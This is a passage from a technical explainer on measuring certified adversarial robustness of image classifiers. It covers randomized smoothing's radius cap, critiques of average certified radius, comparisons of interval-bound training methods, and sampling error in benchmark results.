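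The sudden zeros come from the sample size. Even if all n copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n), because a class with that probability would win every vote with probability α. The largest radius that the procedure can return is therefore

R_max = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the cap is about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25 the cap is 0.95, so no input can count toward certified accuracy at a radius of 1, however robust the model is. More sampling raises the cap very little, since a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies and 5σ about 24 million.

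### What the probabilistic guarantee covers

Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so among 10,000 test images the procedure would wrongly certify at most ten on average. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that turns the measured share of images certified correctly into a lower bound on the true share. At 99.9% confidence, it reduces 61% on 10,000 images to 60.8%, and 49% on 500 images to 48.0%. They call the uncorrected share "approximate certified accuracy" and report it because the difference is small.

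The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, which nobody can evaluate exactly, so a program estimates its prediction by classifying a modest number of noisy copies of the input and abstains if the vote is too close. With 100 copies split between two classes and α = 0.001, the winner needs at least 67 votes. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the program abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

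An attacker can exploit this by moving our cat photograph a distance of 0.6, just inside its certified radius, which could reduce the share of "cat" to 53%. The smoothed classifier would still answer "cat", as certified, but the program with 100 copies would almost always abstain. Certified accuracy therefore overstates the protection for a user who needs an answer every time.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier, and smoothing works badly when the base classifier was trained without noise. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) smoothed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5. Accuracy was zero on at least three quarters of the classes and 98% on the best one, so the smoothed network was predicting almost only one class.

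The radius is measured in L2, so it may not cover the attack an evaluator cares about. On CIFAR-10, a certificate needs a radius of about 1.74 to cover every L∞ change of 8/255. In the table above, certified accuracy has already fallen to 14% at a radius of 1.5, whereas Gowal and colleagues certified 32% directly in L∞ with interval bounds. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) acknowledges the same problem. Its certificates have radii of 0.05 and 0.15, but an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.05 on the protected features can have an L2 length of 0.19 to 0.26.

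The main practical drawback is computing time. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card. At that rate, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 42 hours. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images. Predicting without a certificate takes 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of an image, but still requires 100 runs of the network instead of one.

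### Average certified radius

A curve of certified accuracy against radius is hard to rank, so many researchers reduce it to its average certified radius (ACR):

ACR = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

In the average certified radius, an input counts as zero if the smoothed classifier gets it wrong or abstains. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to evaluate models by this average. It also introduced a training method that increases the certified radius directly.

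ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Suppose five inputs have radii of 0, 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.8. Their average is 3.0/5 = 0.6. Certified accuracy is 60% up to a radius of 0.4, 40% from there to 0.8, and 20% from there to 1.8, so the area is

0.4 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% + 1.0 × 20% = 0.6

This holds for any set of inputs because an input with radius Rᵢ adds 1/N to the height of the curve between radius 0 and Rᵢ, and so adds Rᵢ/N to the area.

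The zeros make a great difference. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different amounts of noise and computed the average radius both over all test images and over the correctly classified ones:

| σ | Average radius, all images | Average radius, correct images | Accuracy on the worst and best class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 68% and 93% |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 42% and 82% |
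| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 21% and 73% |
| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 1% and 41% |

The average radius over correctly classified images keeps rising while the classifier gets worse. At σ = 3, the ratio of the two averages implies that the classifier is right on only about 18% of images. A paper that reports an average radius must therefore state which images the average includes.

The last column shows that noise hurts some classes much more than others. A class with a small, enclosed region loses votes to neighbouring classes as the noise increases. For example, suppose the input is a single number and the base classifier answers "cat" from −1 to 1 and "dog" everywhere else. At 0, the centre of the cat region, "cat" gets 95% of the votes with σ = 0.5 and 68% with σ = 1, and the certified radius shrinks from 0.85 to 0.48. With σ = 2, "cat" gets only 38% of the votes at 0, so the smoothed classifier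 answers "dog" everywhere.

### How the ranking can flip with the sample size

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using ACR. Their first objection is that it can favour a useless classifier. They compare two models on a test set with two equally common classes, using σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One always gives the same answer, so it is right on half the inputs, with p = 1, and wrong on the rest. The other is right on every input with p = 0.9. The last row applies the same formulas to the usual sample size:

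| Noisy copies per input | ACR, constant answer | ACR, p = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The ranking flips twice between 50 and 200 copies, although neither model changes. After that, the constant classifier stays ahead. Its radius on the inputs it gets right grows without limit as n increases, while the other model's radius cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28.

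A constant classifier can also have a higher ACR than real models on a harder task if σ is large enough. With ten equally common classes, σ = 3 and 100,000 noisy copies, its ACR would be 3 × 3.81 / 10, or 1.14. The highest ACR that Sun and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 is 0.844.

### Easy inputs and hard inputs

Their second objection concerns the shape of Φ⁻¹, which is steepest near 1. Raising p from 50% to 51% adds 0.025σ to an input's radius, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.27σ, about eleven times as much. An increase from 10% to 49% adds nothing, because the radius still counts as zero. Training for a high ACR therefore favors raising p further on images the model already classifies reliably, at the expense of images it usually gets wrong.

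Sun and colleagues found this pattern in published training methods. They compared these with plain training on noisy images, the method of Cohen and colleagues. They also built a method that neglects hard images on purpose. It discards training images with a low p partway through, shows the network the easiest ones more often, and searches for noise that still fools the network on them. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 for these two and for CAT-RS, the published method with the highest ACR in that comparison:

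| Radius | Plain noise training | CAT-RS | Hard images discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7% | 62.3% | 59.3% |
| 0.25 | 57.6% | 56.8% | 54.8% |
| 0.5 | 45.7% | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.7% | 38.5% | 38.9% |
| 1.5 | 9.4% | 27.1% | 29.0% |
| **ACR** | **0.562** | **0.757** | **0.760** |

The method that discarded a fifth of its training images has the highest average certified radius (ACR) and the lowest accuracy on unaltered images. At σ = 1, it discarded 42% of its training images and still had the highest ACR. On ImageNet, a simpler version achieved 85% to 97% of the best published method's improvement in ACR over plain training.

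This is good evidence that ACR can rise without robustness improving across the whole test set. The claim that the published methods consistently sacrifice hard inputs is slightly too strong, because in the ImageNet results at σ = 1, CAT-RS matches plain training at radius 0 and beats it at every other radius listed. The gains at large radii are also real, as Sun and colleagues accept, and may be what a user facing large perturbations needs.

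ACR has considerably influenced the field. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customized the base model and claimed the best results to date, and seven of those ten based the claim on ACR without outperforming earlier methods at every radius.

### Replacing the average, or limiting it

For a fixed sample size and α, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. In Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, the best values are 83% at radius 0 (σ = 0.12), 61% at 0.25 (σ = 0.25) and 43% at 0.5 (σ = 0.5). No single model achieves all three, so they describe what a training method can do when the user picks a radius first.

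When the sample size varies, they recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test inputs, estimated with a large n, so that anyone can work out certified accuracy for a smaller sample without running the model again. For their network at σ = 1, certifying a radius of 0.5 with 100 noisy copies and α = 0.01 requires p to be at least 0.81. Since 31.6% of test images reach this level, that is the expected certified accuracy, compared with 36.5% with 100,000 copies and α = 0.001.

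Under this standard, one model is better than another only if, at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, a larger share of its inputs exceeds that threshold. In many pairs, neither model is better. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS is better than one older method, but neither CAT-RS nor plain noise training is better than the other.

The best argument for a single number is that a developer has to choose one σ and one network even when the curves cross, and ACR lets them do so without singling out one radius. The constant classifier is also easy to detect, because its accuracy at radius 0 is only 50% in the two-class example. Neither point answers the objection about easy inputs, and no published reply seems to defend ACR on these grounds.

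A single number can avoid much of that bias if it covers only the radii that matter in use. Suppose no attacker is expected to exceed 0.5. If we join the CIFAR-10 figures above with straight lines, the area under them up to that radius is 0.287 for plain noise training, 0.283 for CAT-RS and 0.273 for the method that discards hard images, which reverses their order by ACR. The evaluator has to state and justify the limit, but ACR also has a limit, at 3.8σ, which depends on the sample size rather than the threat.

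Researchers have continued to use average radii. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) divides ACR by σ because the noise level depends on the scale of each model's internal values. On images, where the scale is fixed, this would favour low noise. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Sun and colleagues tested with plain noise training, σ = 0.5 has the highest ACR, at 0.562, compared with 0.486 for σ = 0.25. Dividing by σ changes these to 1.12 and 1.94. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, a model that estimates people's ages had its largest average radius at the highest noise level tested, where its estimates were less accurate.

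### Reducing the number of noisy copies

Much of the recent work on smoothing tries to reduce the computation needed for sampling, but drawing fewer copies lowers certified accuracy. Certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.5 requires a lower bound on p of at least 84.1%. With 100,000 copies, a class needs about 84.5% of the votes to reach that bound, but with 100 copies it needs 95%. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that the loss of certified accuracy at a given radius depends on how many inputs have a p near the threshold, so it differs between models and datasets. The paper therefore derives a formula for the average loss over all thresholds between 0.5 and 1.

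Other methods avoid most of the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to certify networks with less sampling and without training them on noise. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second model to predict the vote shares, then calibrates the predictions to make the resulting radii conservative.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that need less computation but have a marginal guarantee, which limits errors on average over inputs. The certificates of Cohen and colleagues limit the chance of error for each input. Under a marginal guarantee, certificates could be wrong much more often on one kind of image, such as night scenes, if they were right more often on the rest. That may be enough for estimating certified accuracy over a test set, but it gives weaker protection to someone relying on the certificate for a particular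 image.

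## How the metrics rank the same models differently

The metrics can disagree about which model is best, for real networks as well as invented ones. Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network in eight ways and measured the clean, adversarial and certified accuracy of each version. Three of their CIFAR-10 networks, all at an L∞ budget of 2/255, differ in how much their training relied on interval bounds. PGD training did not use them, IBP training relied on them fully, and MTL-IBP mixed the two. The first three rows below are the published figures. The attack success rate (ASR) is calculated from them with the conversion formula, and the remaining rows by subtraction.

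| | PGD | MTL-IBP | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.67% | 78.82% | 67.49% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 72.41% | 67.69% | 56.10% |
| Certified accuracy | about 0 | 64.41% | 55.99% |
| Wrong before any attack | 11.33% | 21.18% | 32.51% |
| Correct, then broken by an attack | 16.26% | 11.13% | 11.39% |
| Undecided | about 72% | 3.28% | 0.11% |
| ASR on correct inputs | 18.3% | 14.1% | 16.9% |

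The PGD network has the best clean and adversarial accuracy but the worst attack success rate and certified accuracy. MTL-IBP ranks first on those two measures. IBP ranks last on clean and adversarial accuracy but beats the PGD network on the other two.

MTL-IBP's true robust accuracy must be higher than IBP's on these images, because the verifier certified MTL-IBP on 64.41% of them, while attacks reduced IBP's accuracy to 56.10%. The PGD network cannot be ranked with the same certainty, because its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 0 to 72.41%. It is probably near the top of that range, since strong attacks usually give tighter bounds than verifiers do.

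### How certain the "about 0" is

The PGD network's "about 0" comes from the ten failed proofs described earlier. Those failures are consistent with a true rate as high as 26%, at which ten random images would all fail about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰).

De Palma ran a larger test on similar PGD-trained networks, with 500 images each and a limit of 600 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, the verifier certified six images (1.2%) at 2/255 and none at 8/255. If the 500 images are like a random sample, the true share at 2/255 is probably between 0.4% and 2.6%, so "about 0" is a fair description.

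On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, however, the verifier certified 17.4% of images. Mao and colleagues also give "about 0" for their PGD network on that benchmark, again from ten images. If a network's certified accuracy were 17.4%, about 15% of random ten-image samples would contain no certified images. The two networks are different, so both figures could be right, but ten images are too few to tell.

Certified accuracy on the first 500 images of a dataset can be far from the figure for the full dataset. De Palma certified a network on ImageNet64, a version of ImageNet with small images, and got 5.6% on the first 500 but 13.96% on all 50,000. A random sample of 500 would usually come within three percentage points of the full figure. On CIFAR-10, the same comparison gave 64.4% and 64.6%, so the first 500 images there seem to be representative.

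### A tie in adversarial accuracy

At the larger budget of 8/255, the PGD and IBP networks of Mao and colleagues have almost the same adversarial accuracy but very different success rates:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | ASR on correct inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | 54.4% |
| IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 26.9% |

Attacks overturn more than half of the PGD network's correct answers and about a quarter of the IBP network's, so the IBP network is better judged by ASR alone. But the PGD network's clean accuracy is 30 points higher, and it matches the IBP network's accuracy under attack. If attackers altered half of all inputs, the PGD network would be right on about 57% of inputs and the IBP network on 42%.

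The tie is fragile, partly because the networks faced different attacks. Mao and colleagues used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks, and a PGD attack together with the verifier's own search for counterexamples on the others. They consider the two about equally strong, but the choice of attack could easily account for a gap of 0.45 points. The tie also depends on the particular PGD network. De Palma trained one with the same basic design that reached a clean accuracy of 78.16% and an accuracy of 41.62% under AutoAttack, nearly six points higher. EDAC, a refined form of adversarial training that Mao and colleagues also tested, reached 42.48%.

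At 8/255, SABR's adversarial accuracy of 36.11% is higher than the PGD network's, so a method designed for certification appears to beat one designed to resist attacks. But SABR doesn't beat EDAC or De Palma's PGD network.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Each of these methods has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, such as the weight that MTL-IBP gives to the IBP loss. A published result usually comes from one network at one setting. If method A's network has 80% clean accuracy and 62% certified accuracy, and method B's has 76% and 64%, we can't tell which method is better, because A might match or beat B on both measures with other settings.

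Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare methods by their whole trade-off curves, or Pareto fronts. Each curve includes only networks that are not beaten by another network found for the same method. To find these networks, they ran an automated search over 300 combinations of settings for each method and benchmark. Fully verifying every network would have taken too long, so they used faster, incomplete verifiers during the search and then checked a selection of the best networks with a complete verifier.

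No method leads in every setting. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, SABR gives the best results when clean accuracy matters more, and MTL-IBP is best when certified accuracy matters more. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP lead slightly where clean accuracy is high, and SABR and MTL-IBP lead slightly where certified accuracy is high. On handwritten digits at a budget of 0.3, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP perform almost the same.

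The search also found that earlier researchers had tuned many methods poorly. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. The last column shows one network from each new curve:

| Benchmark | Method | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49%, 55.99% | 69.18%, 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60%, 57.11% | 76.33%, 60.94% |
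| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86%, 63.61% | 80.15%, 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82%, 64.41% | 79.87%, 64.54% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77%, 19.82% | 32.12%, 21.60% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44%, 22.14% | 30.82%, 22.20% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58%, 20.96% | 42.10%, 27.42% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97%, 27.73% | 39.75%, 30.67% |

The largest changes are for CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 and SABR on Tiny ImageNet. In the older Tiny ImageNet figures, MTL-IBP beats SABR by more than five points in both clean and certified accuracy. In the newer figures, SABR has higher clean accuracy, while MTL-IBP still has higher certified accuracy. Much of MTL-IBP's apparent advantage came from better tuning.

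Mao and colleagues had already tried to correct poor tuning, and had found a similar effect. On digits at 0.3, the best recent method led IBP by 0.52 points in the published figures, but by only 0.15 after they retuned both. They tuned mainly for certified accuracy, which partly explains why the later search found networks with much better clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of the gain for IBP and CROWN-IBP to moving gradually from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss during training, a step that later researchers had dropped.

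These gains are more likely to come from better settings than from different software. To check whether the software mattered, Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks at 2/255 and 8/255 with the original papers' settings, and mostly got results close to the published ones. For example, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy at 2/255 was 80.04%, compared with 80.11% in the original paper.

At 8/255, the search often failed to improve on earlier certified accuracies, though it found networks with similar certified accuracy and higher clean accuracy. A curve also depends on the search behind it, so a longer search might move it again. Someone who already has well-tuned settings can save computation by varying only the main trade-off weight. Kaulen and colleagues tried 20 values of that weight for MTL-IBP and got curves close to those from their full search, though the full search did better in places at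 2/255.

### Tuning on the test images

Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings for their main results on the test images, as is common, to stay comparable with earlier work. When they instead chose the settings on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the curves were worse for all four methods at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255.

Choosing the best of many scores selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose 300 networks all have a true certified accuracy of 60%. With 10,000 test images, chance typically moves each score by about half a point. If the networks' errors were independent, the best of the 300 would score about 61.4%. Real networks fail on many of the same images, so the effect is smaller, but it grows with the number of settings tried and so favors methods that were tuned more.

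Some of the drop may instead come from less training data, if the final networks trained on only the remaining four fifths of the images.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the inputs that a model might meet, so any accuracy measured on it is uncertain. For an accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen inputs, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 60% measured on 1,000 inputs has a margin of about plus or minus 3 points. The margin is 9.6 points with 100 inputs and about 1 point with 10,000. The calculation is the same for clean, adversarial and certified accuracy, but certified accuracy often has the widest margin because verification is slow, so evaluators use fewer inputs.

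When two models face the same inputs, comparing their margins of error wastes information. Suppose attacks leave model A correct on 600 of 1,000 inputs and model B on 570:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A correct** | 550 | 50 |
| **A wrong** | 20 | 380 |

If the two scores came from separate samples, the 3-point difference would have a margin of error of 4.3 points, and chance could explain it. But the models agree on 930 inputs, which say nothing about which model is better. On the other 70, A wins 50 and B wins 20. With b and c for these two counts, the margin of error of the difference is about

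1.96 × √(b + c) / n

which is 1.6 points here. A's lead of 3 points is therefore unlikely to be chance. An evaluator can make this comparison only with the result for each input, so papers should publish those along with the totals.

Paired comparisons help most when models fail on the same inputs, as certified models often do. For each of 10,000 digit images, Mao and colleagues counted how many of six certifiably trained networks the verifier could certify at a perturbation budget of 0.1. It certified all six on 9,743 images and none on 93. If the networks had failed independently, the expected counts would have been 9,062 and 0.

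Any two of these networks can differ only on the remaining 164 images. The largest gap in certified accuracy among the six is 31 images, between TAPS at 98.52% and CROWN-IBP at 98.21%. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and a PGD attack for the rest. If the two networks had been tested on separate samples, the margin of error would be about 35 images, too large to tell them apart. Because they were tested on the same images, it is at most 1.96 × √164, or 25 images, so the lead looks real. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, though, because six networks form fifteen pairs, and this is the pair with the largest gap.

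Pairing also can't remove luck in training, because two networks trained by the same method from different random starting values will get different scores on the same images. Kaulen and colleagues retrained the networks on their curves three times and found standard deviations of up to half a point. Once they averaged the runs, some networks no longer belonged on the curve. They therefore count a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds half a point. In the 8/255 results of Mao and colleagues, five of the six certifiable methods have certified accuracies within 0.3 points of one another, so their order means little.

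### The best certified results in 2026

Two recent methods use distillation, which means training one network to imitate another, called the teacher. Both use an adversarially trained teacher. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, copies the teacher's probabilities, while CC-Dist, by De Palma, copies the values in the teacher's last hidden layer.

De Palma trained CC-Dist six times and compared it with the same method without a teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, average clean accuracy was 81.59% with the teacher and 79.83% without it, and certified accuracy was 64.43% with it and 63.51% without. The 95% confidence intervals, each about ±0.25 points, don't overlap. Both measures also improved on Tiny ImageNet. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about a point, but certified accuracy hardly changed.

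The table compares individual networks from both methods with the network that has the highest certified accuracy in the tables of Kaulen and colleagues. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy:

| Benchmark | AD-CERT | CC-Dist | Retuned older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21%, 65.08% | 81.55%, 64.60% | 79.87%, 64.54% (MTL-IBP) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69%, 35.84% | 55.13%, 35.52% | 50.98%, 35.35% (IBP) |
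| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06%, 28.19% | 43.78%, 27.88% | 39.75%, 30.67% (MTL-IBP) |
| Digits, 0.3 | 98.85%, 93.98% | not reported | 98.52%, 94.00% (IBP) |

Melis and colleagues claim that AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks on every benchmark they tested. This no longer holds on Tiny ImageNet, where the retuned MTL-IBP is about 2.5 points ahead and a retuned SABR network, at 40.61% and 28.86%, also beats AD-CERT on both measures. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, the standard-width network that Ladner and colleagues describe for the 2026 verification competition has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, about a point more than AD-CERT. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, AD-CERT leads TAPS by one image out of 10,000.

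At 8/255, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy in these papers, 40.39%, with a clean accuracy of 54.84%. Unlike the ReLU networks, it is designed to limit how much its outputs can change when the input changes. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is only 56.94%, well below that of the ReLU networks. Certified accuracy for ReLU networks at 8/255 has risen slowly, from the 32.04% that Gowal and colleagues reported in 2018 to 35.84% with AD-CERT.

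The two distillation methods also rank differently depending on the metric. Melis and colleagues trained both with the same software, teacher and verifier, and got these results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% | 10.17% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% | 3.18% |

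CC-Dist leads on the first two measures and AD-CERT leads on certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy is between 59.80% and 69.97% for CC-Dist, and between 65.20% and 68.38% for AD-CERT. Either model could be more robust, but AD-CERT's robustness is easier to prove.

Even that advantage may be smaller than it looks, because CC-Dist had a certified accuracy of 64.60% in De Palma's own tests, almost five points more than in this comparison. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap, and say the teacher is the main remaining difference between the two setups.

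### Which metric to use for which decision

For the three CIFAR-10 networks at the start of this section, the best choice depends on the question:

| Question | Metric | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| Which is right most often when nobody attacks? | Clean accuracy | PGD |
| Which is right most often under the attacks that were run? | Adversarial accuracy | PGD |
| Which loses the smallest share of its correct answers? | ASR on correct inputs, with clean accuracy | MTL-IBP |
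| Which has the most answers that no allowed change can overturn? | Certified accuracy | MTL-IBP |
| Whose true robust accuracy do we know most precisely? | Share of undecided inputs | IBP |

A researcher choosing a training method to develop further needs to compare the methods' trade-off curves rather than one network from each, because a single network's scores mostly reflect how it was tuned.

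Which network to deploy depends partly on how often attacks happen. Suppose attackers alter one input in ten, within the budget. Against the attacks that Mao and colleagues ran, the PGD network would be right on about 87% of all inputs and MTL-IBP on 78%. If a future attack fooled the PGD network on every altered input, the network would still classify the other nine tenths at its usual accuracy. It would then be right on 79.8% of all inputs, still ahead of MTL-IBP.

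In this worst case, MTL-IBP's certificates guarantee that it has the higher overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 13% of inputs. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If a single successful attack could cause serious harm, certified accuracy may matter more even when attacks are rare.
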